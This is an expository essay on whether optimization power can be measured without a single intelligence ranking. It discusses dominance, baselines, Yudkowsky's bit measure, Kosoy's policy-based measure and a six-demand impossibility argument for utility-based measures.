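# Whether optimization power can be defined without a single intelligence ranking

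## What it takes to rank minds

Optimization power is an agent's capacity to bring about outcomes that rank high by some goal. An agent here is anything that acts on its surroundings in response to what it observes, such as a person, a dog, a chess program or a company. Since the 2000s, researchers in artificial intelligence and decision theory have proposed several formal measures of this capacity, and people who worry about advanced AI rely on some version of the idea whenever they call a system "smarter than" humans.

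Talk of more and less intelligent minds suggests a single line, with mice near one end, people further along and perhaps machines beyond them. Such a line puts every pair of agents in order, however little they have in common, and the idea of reaching goals doesn't obviously require such an order. To some extent, we can say how capable an agent is at reaching goals without placing all minds on one line. For example, we don't need a general theory of minds to say that a grandmaster is better at chess than a beginner. It is harder to say how far such comparisons extend once the agents, their goals and their circumstances differ.

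### Goals, policies and environments

An outcome is a way things can turn out, described in as much detail as the purpose requires. A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better but does not show how much better one is than another. If we know only that someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, we cannot tell whether she likes coffee almost as much as tea or barely more than water.

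The numbers a utility function assigns to outcomes carry that information because they also have to rank gambles. If she is indifferent between coffee for certain and a coin flip between tea and water, then setting tea at 1 and water at 0 puts coffee at 0.5. Decision theorists call a gamble with known probabilities a lottery, and its expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the standard result that if preferences over lotteries obey certain axioms, some utility function represents them, and it is unique up to multiplying every number by the same positive constant and adding another constant. The zero and unit of the Celsius scale are arbitrary in the same way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out, 43 °C is as much hotter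 than 41 °C as 29 °C is than 27 °C, but such a scale doesn't justify calling one temperature "twice as hot" as another. Likewise, "a gain of 0.3 in utility" has no meaning until someone chooses a scale.

With only an ordering of states, it is easy to tell whether a system is moving up the order. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, notes that comparing how strongly two systems optimize is harder and typically requires something more, such as a probability measure or a utility function.

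The usual model of an agent comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward. Legg and Hutter (2007) use it in *Universal Intelligence* to make precise their informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent and the environment take turns. The environment provides an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the whole history so far. The environment is a similar rule that assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward. The value of a policy in an environment is its expected total reward there. None of these definitions depend on how the agent works internally.

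Their Two Coins Game illustrates the parts. Each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses the number of heads, keeping both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, "one" is right half the time, and "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time, so the policy "always guess one" earns an average of 50 cents a round. If the coins may be biased, a better policy is to count the results and change the guess when they look lopsided. The reward defines the goal and is part of the environment, so testing an agent on another goal means giving it another environment.

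Even ranking agents by total reward requires deciding how much early reward counts relative to late reward. Legg and Hutter describe two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. The other explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and earns 1.0 per cycle from then on. After 100 cycles the quick agent leads by 90 to 36. The explorer draws level at cycle 640, and after 1,000 cycles it is ahead by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter remove the decision from their formula by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so that each environment already contains its own weighting of early against late reward. This only moves the choice from the scoring rule to the list of environments.

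### Rankings with gaps

A total ranking compares every pair, allows ties, and is transitive, meaning that if X does at least as well as Y, and Y at least as well as Z, then X does at least as well as Z. Marathon finishing times give a total ranking. Without transitivity, judgments of "better" can form a cycle. The classic illustration in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a stamp collector whose preferences among three stamps form such a cycle. A dealer can charge her ten cents each time she swaps for a stamp she prefers, and after three swaps she has her original stamp and thirty cents less.

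A partial order is transitive but may leave some pairs unranked, or "incomparable". (Mathematicians call it a "preorder" if two different things can tie.) For example, "is an ancestor of" orders you and your grandmother but not you and your cousin. Unranked pairs are often harmless. Someone who knows which of five objects she likes best can choose it without ranking the other four.

Calling two options incomparable is different from calling them equal. The standard argument for incomparability uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the two were equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but to many people it doesn't seem to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports several ways of resisting the conclusion that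 the careers are incomparable. One career may be better without our being able to tell which, or "better" may be vague, as "bald" is. Ruth Chang, another philosopher, holds that such options are comparable by a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, as when Mozart and Michelangelo are "on a par" in creativity.

When agents' scores are known, we can settle part of this dispute by comparing them. One agent dominates another over a stated class of environments if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Similarly, a flat that is cheaper, larger and quieter than another dominates it if price, size and noise are all you care about. But if each agent does better than the other in some environment, neither dominates, and it remains open to philosophical argument whether there is still a correct order of their overall capability.

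The way to compare every pair of minds is scalarization, which combines many scores into one number. School grade averages and decathlon points do this. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) covers methods for comparing and ranking alternatives by several criteria.

### Three agents

A small example distinguishes these ideas. Each score below is the agent's probability of success at a task of the given kind, and we know the scores exactly.

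| Agent | Strategy | Persuasion | Manual dexterity | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.633 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.667 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.333 |

A and B each dominate C, so C is the weakest of the three however much dexterity matters. A and B are incomparable, since A is ahead in strategy and persuasion and B is ahead in dexterity. They are not tied, because an agent with each of A's scores raised by 0.01 would dominate A but still not dominate B.

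B ranks first by plain average, but A ranks first by majority of tasks, two to one. If only strategy and persuasion count, A dominates B, so both methods rank A first.

The average is also sensitive to small changes in the weights. A leads B by 0.3 in each of its two good areas and trails by 0.7 in dexterity. If dexterity has weight *w* and the other two areas share the rest, A's weighted average minus B's is 0.3(1 − *w*) − 0.7*w*, or 0.3 − *w*. So A wins whenever dexterity counts for less than 30 percent. The plain average gives it 33.3 percent, so B wins, but lowering that weight by four points would put A ahead. No choice of weights puts C above A or B.

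The ranking by average can also change under a reasonable change in what counts as success. If the test requires two successes in a row, on independent attempts, each score is squared, and A now averages 0.497 against B's 0.473. Squaring keeps the order within each task, so dominance and the majority count don't change. An average depends on the sizes of the gaps as well as their direction, so anyone who ranks by average has to justify those sizes.

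Real comparisons of AI systems have the same problem, and their data are also noisy. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, examined public rankings of agents built on language models and computed how far the mix of tasks would have to shift before a leader loses its lead, measured as the total weight removed plus the total weight added. In the example, the shift is about 0.067 for B's lead over A. It is infinite when one agent leads in every group of tasks, as A does over C. The ranking can also depend on the judge. On one benchmark, human experts' labels put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while an automatic judge's labels put GPT-4o first. On a set of 500 software-repair tasks, 39 of the 45 pairs among the top ten entries were too close to call under Huang's criteria, which include a minimum gap of two percentage points. Even with perfect data, though, A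 and B in the table have no order until somebody chooses a rule.

### Competence and position

Agent A's dexterity score of only 0.2 could mean that it controls its hands badly or that it has bad hands. Bad control is a problem of competence, which is how well an agent chooses, while bad hands are a problem of position, which is what an agent's body, resources and situation let it bring about. Some measures capture competence, some capture position, and some capture a mixture.

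In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed scoring optimization by how improbable a result at least as good would be without an optimizer. The economist Robin Hanson commented on the post that it was not yet clear what separated this from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with raw optimization power in an arbitrary domain.

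Other readers of *Measuring Optimization Power* gave two cases in which what an agent can achieve depends on its position rather than its competence. In the first, the village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now bring about far more than Einstein can, but nobody would call him more intelligent. In the second, a brilliant AI runs on a machine that has sensors and a power supply but no way to affect anything outside itself, so the AI would score nothing on a measure based only on results.

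In the agent-environment model, a policy is a rule that maps histories to actions. The password is part of the idiot's history, not his policy, although knowing something looks like a fact about the mind. With the same history, Einstein would do at least as well. A test of competence therefore has to vary only the policy, keeping the environment, the available actions and the history the same. A measure of position instead evaluates what the situation would allow under the best possible policy.

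*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes one such measure. Turner and colleagues begin by defining the power of a state as the value of the best policy from there on, averaged over the goals an agent might have. This measure doesn't depend on any actual agent's choices. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, instead considers all the lotteries over final outcomes that an agent could obtain through some strategy. On Tarsney's simplest definition, one situation confers more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and some others. Surviving usually confers more power than being destroyed, since a survivor can still choose to do nothing. But most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so position, like competence, can turn out to be only partially ordered.

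Outside formal theory, a mind is hard to separate from its equipment. Huang stresses that an AI agent's leaderboard score reflects the model together with its tools, instructions, stopping rule and budget. To isolate the model's contribution, one would need to run several models, each with the same several sets of equipment.

### Four choices

Anyone who builds a measure of optimization power has to make four choices, openly or not.

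1. *Whose goal?* Yudkowsky scores an agent by its own preference ordering, which an observer may first have to infer. A benchmark uses the tester's goal, and by that standard a chess program that is trying to lose looks hopeless. Turner and colleagues average over many goals.

2. *Which baseline?* A baseline is the probability distribution, over outcomes or over policies, that stands for no optimization. In the Two Coins Game, "always guess one" earns 50 cents a round. A player who guesses at random earns about 33 cents, and one who always guesses "none" earns 25. The same policy is thus worth 17 cents or 25 cents above baseline, depending on which of these players stands for no skill.

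3. *Which environments?* Dropping dexterity turned A and B from incomparable agents into a clear winner and loser. Adding environments works the other way. It can turn dominance into incomparability, though it can never reverse it.

4. *How to combine the results?* A weighted average presupposes that success in one environment trades off against success in another. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) finds this assumption in Legg and Hutter's formal measure, which gives every environment a weight and adds up the values. Judging agents by their worst score avoids weights but still compares scores across tasks, and it puts B first, with 0.5 against A's 0.2. Working from the order within each task alone has its own cost: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof by Steedman and Krause that no rule for merging several such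 orders meets four plausible-looking conditions and also always delivers a complete, transitive ranking. Dominance needs no weights and no comparison between tasks, and it leaves A and B unranked.

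## Bits of optimization: how small a target was hit

The measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* scores one result under one goal, using a preference ordering and a baseline. It therefore needs no list of environments and no rule for combining scores. An agent that gets what it wants has steered events into a small group of outcomes that it ranks highly, and the score measures how small that group is.

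### The calculation

There are four steps.

1. Rank the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences.
2. Give each outcome its baseline probability, which is the chance it would have with no optimization.
3. Find the outcome that actually occurred, and add up the baseline probabilities of that outcome and every other one that ranks at least as high.
4. Take minus the base-2 logarithm of the total.

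An outcome *x* scores −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as *x*) bits, where P is the probability under the baseline.

Suppose a traveller ranks the eight restaurants in a town and gets a table at her second favourite. If the baseline is a random pick among the eight, the chance of doing at least that well is 2/8, so her result scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. Her favourite would have scored 3 bits and her least favourite 0. Each additional bit halves the probability of doing at least as well by chance, so a one-in-a-million result scores 19.9 bits. Yudkowsky chose a logarithm because skilled work often produces results much rarer than that. For example, randomly shuffling the letters of a book would take far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

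Her score depends on the baseline, even if her preferences and her dinner stay the same. If the baseline is a visitor who follows the crowd, and the crowd ends up at one of her two favourites half the time, she gets 1 bit. If the baseline is someone who walks in without a plan, and her favourites are so often full that this person gets a table at one of them only one time in 16, she gets 4 bits.

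Even if every outcome is treated as equally likely, someone must still decide which outcomes are possible. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on AI safety, illustrated this in 2012 with an agent whose goal is to print the smallest non-negative whole number. Printing 0 scores about 33 bits on a ten-digit printer and about 66 bits on a twenty-digit printer. The task is equally trivial on both, but the score doubles because the second printer can print many more numbers larger than 0.

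Zero bits means the worst outcome, not an absence of skill. Picking one of eight restaurants at random averages about 1.1 bits, so a single result of 1 or 2 bits is no sign that anyone was trying to choose well.

### Actions with uncertain results

Agents usually choose actions without being sure of the outcome. The simplest extension is to score an action by its expected bits, the average score of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If the traveller's plan has a 50% chance of getting her favourite restaurant (3 bits) and a 50% chance of getting her fourth favourite (1 bit), it scores 2 bits.

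Bits from independent problems add up, so a robot that always brings an eight-state puzzle to its single best state scores 3 bits on one puzzle and 6 bits on two, though its skill hasn't changed. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* noticed this and suggested calling the running total "optimization pressure exerted" and keeping "optimization power" for the expected score on a run, which doesn't grow with the number of puzzles. Using the expected score also prevents one lucky or unlucky result from being taken as the agent's ability.

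But averaging bits builds in an attitude to risk. Suppose the traveller's utilities for the eight restaurants run from 7 for the best down to 0 for the worst. A plan with an even chance of the best and the worst has an expected utility of 3.5, so she prefers a guaranteed table at her fourth favourite, which is worth 4. Yet the gamble averages 1.5 bits and the guaranteed table scores only 1, so she gets a lower score for choosing what she prefers. Averaging bits in effect uses the bit count as her utility function, but that count depends partly on the baseline, which has nothing to do with her attitude to risk.

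Yudkowsky mentioned another route for cases where the agent's utility function is known. Instead of averaging the bits of outcomes, compute the expected utility of the plan, and then work out how rare plans at least that good are among all possible plans. The certain table then beats the gamble, as it should. The baseline now has to cover plans instead of outcomes. (Formulas that use the sizes of utility differences more directly have difficulties of their own.)

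### One goal at a time

Measuring optimization in bits doesn't require a ranking of minds. We can compare any two agents by their bits for one goal and one baseline, but we can't infer from that how they would do with another goal. Agents A and B from the earlier table would still be incomparable overall if we scored them in bits.

The measure needs a total ranking of outcomes, though not of intelligences. If someone finds careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist incomparable and becomes a lawyer, they have no definite score, because it is unclear whether to include the probability of becoming a clarinettist in the sum. Alex Altair, a researcher at Dovetail, explicitly requires a total ranking in his version of the measure, because without one we wouldn't know whether to credit a process with getting past a given state.

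We also have to know what the agent wants, because a goal chosen after the fact can make any outcome look optimized. If we flip a coin 30 times and then declare that someone wanted exactly the sequence that came up, that person appears to have exerted 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky's answer is to count the length of the goal's description as part of the explanation. Describing an arbitrary sequence of 30 flips takes about 30 bits, so an explanation that includes a hidden optimizer is no shorter than a list of the flips. Attributing a goal is useful only if the goal and the agent's power together give a shorter account of what happens.

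He also argued that a highly optimized result is strong evidence that an optimizer was at work. One reader compared this to a familiar mistake with p-values. If we knew that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result would be evidence *against* an optimizer, even though chance produces a result that good only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is correct, because the bit count measures only how unlikely the result is by chance, and the inference also depends on how likely an optimizer would be to produce it.

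### Can bits under two goals be compared?

Yudkowsky wanted to compare minds with different utility functions. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, a follow-up from October 2008, he considered scoring a system by the average utility it achieves. He rejected this because the zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, which would be tolerable for tracking one system over time but not for comparing different minds. Rarity seems to provide a common unit, since 20 bits means roughly one in a million whether the goal is a chess win or a good dinner.

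A reader named Toby tested this with two tasks that each require an output of 10 million binary digits. In the first, the digits must be all zeros or all ones, so only two strings qualify and success is worth 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success is worth fewer bits. Yet a few lines of code solve the first task, and most of us would say that the song takes more intelligence.

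Yudkowsky replied that the first problem seems easy only because humans see the pattern at once. He is right that the uniform string is harder to find for a searcher that tries random strings and learns only whether each try succeeded. Bits measure how hard a target is to find by blind search. Toby's intuition was about how hard it is for a thinker to find, and the two difficulties differ whenever the problem has a structure that a thinker can use.

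A comment on Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) gives a starker example of the gap. One task is to find the number that, added to a given number, produces a given total. The other is to find a combination of true and false values that makes a complicated logical formula true. If the sizes are chosen so that a random guess has the same chance at both, solving either task counts as the same number of bits. Subtraction solves the first, but nobody knows a fast general method for the second, and a program that had one would be vastly more capable than a pocket calculator.

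The goal can also cap the score. An AI that only wants a certain coin not to land heads can score at most about 1 bit, even if, as another reader imagined, it vaporizes the coin and then builds a vast star-powered installation to make sure the coin is gone.

So we can say that one result was rarer than another, each against its own baseline. But the agent with the rarer result wasn't necessarily more competent, and may not even have had the harder job.

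Bits also don't measure how much a result is worth. Armstrong objected in 2012 that an AI might find a solution ten thousand bits harder to hit than the best human one but only slightly better, and that such an AI is nothing to fear. Commenters answered that this is a feature of the problem being solved. If half of all solutions already achieve 99 percent of the possible value, one bit of optimization is enough to reach that level, and the next hundred bits can add almost nothing. That seems a fair defence of bits as a measure of optimization, but it means accepting Armstrong's point about danger, because a large bit count alone doesn't show that much is at stake.

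### A world without the agent

The baseline is supposed to describe what would happen without optimization, which is surprisingly hard to specify. The difficulty shows up in an example that Abram Demski, a researcher in the theory of agency, discusses in *Meaning and Agency* (2023). A friend is driving Yudkowsky to the airport, and Yudkowsky can predict that they will arrive but not which turns they will take. To measure the friend's optimization, we might use a baseline in which the car turns at random at every junction.

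Suppose there are ten junctions with three exits each, and only one route reaches the airport. Turning at random succeeds once in 59,049 tries, so arriving counts as nearly 16 bits of optimization against that baseline. But Yudkowsky believes that a capable friend is driving and will probably get there whichever way the car turns. If he gives arrival a probability of 98 percent, and we use that as the baseline, arriving counts as only 0.03 bits. With such a baseline, we would find less optimization in an agent the better we understood it.

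To avoid this, Demski notes, the baseline has to exclude the agency we are trying to measure while keeping everything else we believe. He thinks the resulting notion can be useful but the construction is rather artificial. It is not always obvious what counts as "everything else". For example, if the friend had never existed, the car might be in a garage, and Yudkowsky might be on a train.

Armstrong reached the same difficulty by considering the agent's own existence. The baseline assigns probabilities to worlds without the agent, but the outcome we want to score includes the agent. We therefore have to decide which world without the agent counts as otherwise the same, and a powerful agent may have changed so much that no choice is natural. He suggested describing worlds coarsely enough that the two can match, but the person measuring then also has to choose how coarse the description should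 be.

Altair's account avoids some of this by starting with a dynamical system rather than with agents. A dynamical system is a set of possible states and a rule that determines how each state leads to the next. Given an ordering of the states and a probability distribution over them, a state's "absolute optimization" is Yudkowsky's score. The optimization over a period is the later state's score minus the earlier state's.

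Three coins have eight equally likely combinations, which can be ranked by the number of heads. No heads scores 0 bits, one head 0.19, two heads 1 and three heads 3. A process that moves the coins from one head to three therefore does 2.81 bits of optimization, and one that leaves them unchanged does none. Subtracting the starting state's score removes the unearned credit that a blind pick received.

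Optimization in this sense doesn't require a mind. Altair's running example is a set of space probes that land all over a foggy planet and keep rolling to the same few spots, because the surface is full of craters. The craters are optimizing relative to what we would expect on an unknown surface, but most of the surprise disappears if we include them in our expectations. A rocket that carries samples home raises the same issue. We could compare its arrival with all positions in the surrounding space, or only with the orbits that its fuel allows, which gives fewer bits. Altair treats it as a fact about measurement that there isn't always one objective baseline, and that a score depends on what you want to measure against. This position is sensible, but it means giving up on a single number that depends only on the agent.

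The vocabulary is still unsettled. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a page of definitions, reserves "optimization power" for optimization per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. So two optimizers that reach the same state at different speeds have done the same number of bits of optimization but have different optimization power. The page also lists properties that bits don't measure, including robustness and how easily a system can be pointed at a different target.

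### Effort, wealth and "efficient cross-domain optimization"

The formula doesn't account for how the agent found its result. Keeping the best of a million random tries typically scores about 20 bits, the same as thinking for a minute and getting a one-in-a-million answer on the first try. Several of Yudkowsky's readers objected that a measure of optimization that ignores the number of tries gives full credit to exhaustive search.

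In the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, defenders of the measure replied that the outcome already reflects time limits. If an AI using exhaustive search needs a thousand years but will be destroyed in one, it achieves nothing and scores accordingly. The critic answered that exhaustive search then gets one score for ten minutes and another for ten years. Both points are right, and the two sides ended close to agreeing that the score belongs to a whole system, including its program, hardware, energy and time, rather than to the program alone.

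Optimization power measured in bits therefore mixes competence with position, as Hanson's remark about wealth suggested. Armstrong gave the example of an idiot king who has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant. He didn't count this as a flaw, since we may well want to know how powerful a system actually is.

Yudkowsky defined intelligence more narrowly, as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, was not cross-domain, because it optimized chess positions superbly but could do nothing else. A human can watch bees build hives and beavers build dams, and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Evolution also works across many domains, since it produced both the bee and the beaver, but it is inefficient because it needed an enormous number of real experiments. Yudkowsky wrote in *Economic Definition of Intelligence*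 that human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would turn out far better products.

Measuring "cross-domain" optimization requires two choices that the bit count avoided, which domains to include and how to add up performance over them. The list can't include every possible domain because, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, no mind can optimize in all possible universes, most of which contain no order to exploit. He also gave no formula for the sum, which leaves open whether an agent with 50 bits in one domain and 10 in another beats one with 30 in each.

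To measure how efficient an optimizer is, Yudkowsky proposed dividing the optimization by the resources used. Hanson replied that this wouldn't work. He preferred what economists call a production function, which describes how output on a task varies with each of many inputs, and he thought the hard part would be deciding which inputs count as "intelligence".

Yudkowsky conceded that his division was naive. He imagined one mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations and another that gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the second mind is probably better designed. Bits are logarithmic, so an 80-bit target is about a trillion times smaller than a 40-bit one, and blind search would gain only one bit from doubling its number of tries. Dividing bits by tries also makes the same blind search look worse the longer it runs. One try yields about one bit, while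 a million tries yield about 20 bits, or 0.00002 bits each.

Market prices could in principle put all the inputs on one scale, as they do for a firm. Yudkowsky objected that somebody has to set the prices, and that stupid investors will set them badly. If a mind would trade one unit of memory for two of processing power, memory may really be worth that much, or the mind may just be bad at using processors.

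He decided that he had really described an ordering by better performance with the same resources. "I might have to be content with a partial ordering among intelligences," he wrote. Under this test, two programs are incomparable if one plays better on a laptop and the other plays better on a supercomputer, even within a single game. It is also unclear what "the same resources" means when the resources differ in kind. A commenter on *Aiming at the Target*, Yudkowsky's preceding post in the series, asks how to compare the resources of a new superintelligent AI that can only talk to people with those of someone carrying a lot of powerful weapons.

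The effort a method uses is easier to account for when every method's effort is measured in the same unit. In *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) measure biological intelligence as the base-10 logarithm of a ratio, the work a random walk would need to reach the goal divided by the work the organism uses. An organism that uses 100 units of work where a random walk would use 10,000 scores 2. They apply the measure to amoebae that move along chemical gradients, among other cases. Like Yudkowsky's score, theirs starts from a blind baseline, but it counts the effort saved instead of the rarity of the result, so it can distinguish a lucky hit from an exhaustive search. Each score still covers only one problem, so assessing a whole organism requires combining scores across problems.

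### Counting policies instead of outcomes

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, applied Yudkowsky's calculation to policies instead of outcomes. For a given goal and set of beliefs about the environment, her measure uses the probability that a policy drawn at random from a distribution favouring simple policies would do at least as well as the agent's. The score is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability.

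"Simple" here means that a short computer program can produce the policy. A program of *n* bits gets a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so the score is close to the length of the shortest program that does as well as the agent. This deals with Toby's puzzle. If a 200-bit program can print 10 million identical digits, doing so scores at most about 200 bits instead of nearly 10 million. A program that composes a pleasant song is presumably longer, so the song now scores higher, as Toby thought it should.

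This baseline also isolates competence, since only the policy varies, so the idiot king gets no credit for the power his position gives him. Calculating it requires considering what would happen if the agent chose differently, not what the world would be like without the agent.

When the goal is unknown, Kosoy's full definition subtracts the length of the goal's description and a penalty for unusual beliefs, then uses the goal and beliefs that give the highest score. This turns Yudkowsky's remark about the 30 coin flips into a formula. Behaviour scores high only if it is much harder to specify than its goal. We can describe any behaviour as the perfect pursuit of a goal such as "do exactly this", but that goal takes as long to describe as the behaviour itself, so the score falls to about zero.

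There are costs. Program length depends on the programming language. For general-purpose languages, switching changes the score by no more than a fixed amount, but that amount can be larger than the gap between two particular agents, and then the choice of language decides which of them comes out ahead. (Legg and Hutter rely on the same notion of simplicity to weight environments.)

A more serious problem is that length ignores computing time. A short program can play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation, though it would not finish on any real computer. If only length counts, perfect chess is therefore an unimpressive achievement, and the problem of exhaustive search returns. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy treats the version without computing limits as a toy model and expects a realistic one to count computation as well.

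One of Kosoy's earlier definitions measures a policy's complexity by the length of a program, the time and memory the program needs to prepare the policy, and the time and memory the policy needs when it runs. It takes logarithms of the times and adds up all five quantities, each multiplied by a coefficient that Kosoy calls its price. This is more precise than "divide by resources", but it is still scalarization. Someone has to decide how much memory is equivalent to an hour of preparation, and changing the coefficients can reverse the ranking of two policies that are good in different ways.

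Swapping policies while everything else stays fixed also requires a clear boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Kosoy and Alexander Appel object to this boundary in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021) because physics doesn't clearly define one. A person's notebook, or the tools and instructions around a language model, can count as part of the agent or part of its surroundings, and that choice changes which policies can be compared.

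## Why no measure built on utilities meets every demand

Bits depend on the order of outcomes but not on how far apart their utilities are. For example, a patient will end up bedridden, walking with a stick or walking unaided, and her utilities for these outcomes are 0, 3 and 4. Without treatment, each outcome has a probability of one third. A safe treatment guarantees that she will walk with a stick. A risky one leaves her either bedridden or walking unaided, with equal probability.

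| Option | Expected utility | Expected bits |
|---|---|---|
| Safe treatment | 3 | 0.58 |
| No treatment (baseline) | 2.33 | 0.72 |
| Risky treatment | 2 | 0.79 |

The two columns rank the options in opposite orders. In the restaurant example, averaging bits favoured a gamble the traveller would have refused. Here the risky treatment is worse for the patient than no treatment, but it still gets the most bits. This happens because the patient places the middle outcome, the stick, three quarters of the way from worst to best, while its bit score is only 37 percent of the way.

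We could give up on distances and use only orderings, as Altair does in *Draft introduction to optimization*, but then many risky results can't be compared. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) gives the example of one agent that gets its best or its third-best outcome with equal probability, and another that gets its second-best with 99 percent probability and its fourth-best otherwise. The ordering alone doesn't determine which did better. A measure in bits does, but only because its distances come from the baseline. It seems more natural to take them from the agent's utility function, so that a bit count would reflect how much better an outcome is.

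### Six demands

In *Optimisation Measures*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) tried to find a measure of this kind, hoping to do for optimization what Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had done for information. Their measure takes a baseline, the probability a plan gives each outcome, and a utility function, and returns a number. They wrote down six formal demands for the measure to meet.

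1. *Continuity.* A small enough change in the probabilities or utilities makes only a small change in the score.
2. *No dependence on the unit.* Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. *No dependence on the zero point.* So does adding the same constant to every utility.
4. *Zero for no gain.* A plan with the same expected utility as the baseline scores zero.
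5. *Strict monotonicity.* A plan with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. *Averaging.* If the agent tosses a coin to choose between two plans, the score is the average of the two plans' scores, and likewise for any other odds.

Demands 2 and 3 are hard to give up, because a utility function has no natural unit or zero. The averaging demand is that each outcome has its own score and a plan's score is the average over what might happen. It comes from an analogy with Shannon entropy, which is the average information in the possible outcomes.

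Yudkowsky's measure in bits meets demands 2, 3 and 6 and fails the others. The table shows that it fails 4 and 5. It fails continuity when two outcomes become equally good. If the patient's utility for walking with the stick rises gradually from 3 to 4, the score for walking unaided stays at 1.58 bits until the two utilities are equal, then suddenly drops to 0.58.

A reader of *Optimisation Measures* questioned demands 4 and 5 with an example. Someone who wants to maximize income could either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. The reader asked why we should assume that the robbery takes less optimization. One reply was that we may want to credit only useful optimization, and needn't be impressed by a difficult crime that brings in little. I think the reader has identified a real choice between measuring how hard a result is to reach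 and measuring how good it is for the agent. Accepting the fifth demand means choosing the second before considering any formula.

### What the six demands leave

Proposition 1 of *Optimisation Measures* states that a measure meets all six demands exactly when it is the expected value of a rescaled utility function, with its zero set so that the baseline scores nothing. In symbols, the score is

*a* × (expected utility of the plan − expected utility of the baseline).

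The factor *a* is positive. It can depend on the baseline and the goal but not on the plan, and it must halve if all the utilities double.

The averaging demand makes a plan's score the average of the scores of its single outcomes. Strict monotonicity means that ranking plans by this average gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility. The outcome scores are therefore a utility function for the same preferences, and the standard uniqueness result leaves only the unit and the zero point open. The fourth demand fixes the zero point. Demands 2 and 3 ensure that the score depends on the preferences and not on the numbers we first used to represent them, and continuity prevents the unit from changing abruptly. Conversely, any score of this form meets all six demands.

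For the patient, a treatment with a 75 percent chance of walking unaided and a 25 percent chance of staying bedridden has an expected utility of 3, the same as walking with a stick for certain. Raising the 75 percent slightly makes the treatment better than the certain outcome, and lowering it slightly makes the treatment worse. The score for walking with a stick must therefore lie exactly three quarters of the way from the worst score to the best, however common that outcome is under the baseline.

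(One goal has to be left out. If an agent is indifferent among all outcomes, demand 4 gives every plan a score of zero. But we can approach indifference by shrinking any utility function towards zero, and demand 2 keeps the score constant all the way, so the score jumps at the end and continuity fails.)

### The seventh demand

Apart from that case, the six demands are consistent. The "impossibility" in the post's full title depends on a seventh demand, that the measure be "interesting and not weird". An "interesting" measure should lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utility directly, so one that just repeats expected utility doesn't qualify. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call the seventh demand the most important and the hardest to formalize. They treat Proposition 1 as moderately strong evidence that no measure meets all seven, but leave open that a clever choice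 of *a* might produce one.

Their own example of a measure that meets the six divides the gain in expected utility by the utility difference between two fixed outcomes. This works only for goals that rank the first outcome above the second, since otherwise the sign flips. Dividing by the gap between the best and worst outcomes instead fixes this, and the safe treatment then scores 0.17 and the risky one −0.08. But if we add to the list a terrible outcome with a utility of −1,000 that no option could bring about, the safe treatment's score falls below 0.001, although nothing that can happen has changed. The "not weird" demand is meant to rule out this kind of brittleness.

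It is better to divide by the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, which measures how much the patient's utility varies without treatment. The safe treatment then scores 0.39 and the risky one −0.20, and impossible outcomes don't affect the scores. This measure meets the six demands as long as utility is uncertain under the baseline. It doesn't look weird to me, but it probably isn't interesting, because it is still only expected utility in a convenient unit. That can't be proved, because the demand to be interesting is informal.

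Before stating their demands, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried putting utilities inside the logarithm. They measured utility upward from the worst outcome and calculated the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The score is minus the logarithm of that share. For our patient, walking with a stick and walking unaided together supply all of the baseline's expected utility, so the safe treatment scores 0 bits. The risky treatment averages 0.40 bits, so the two treatments are still ranked in the wrong order.

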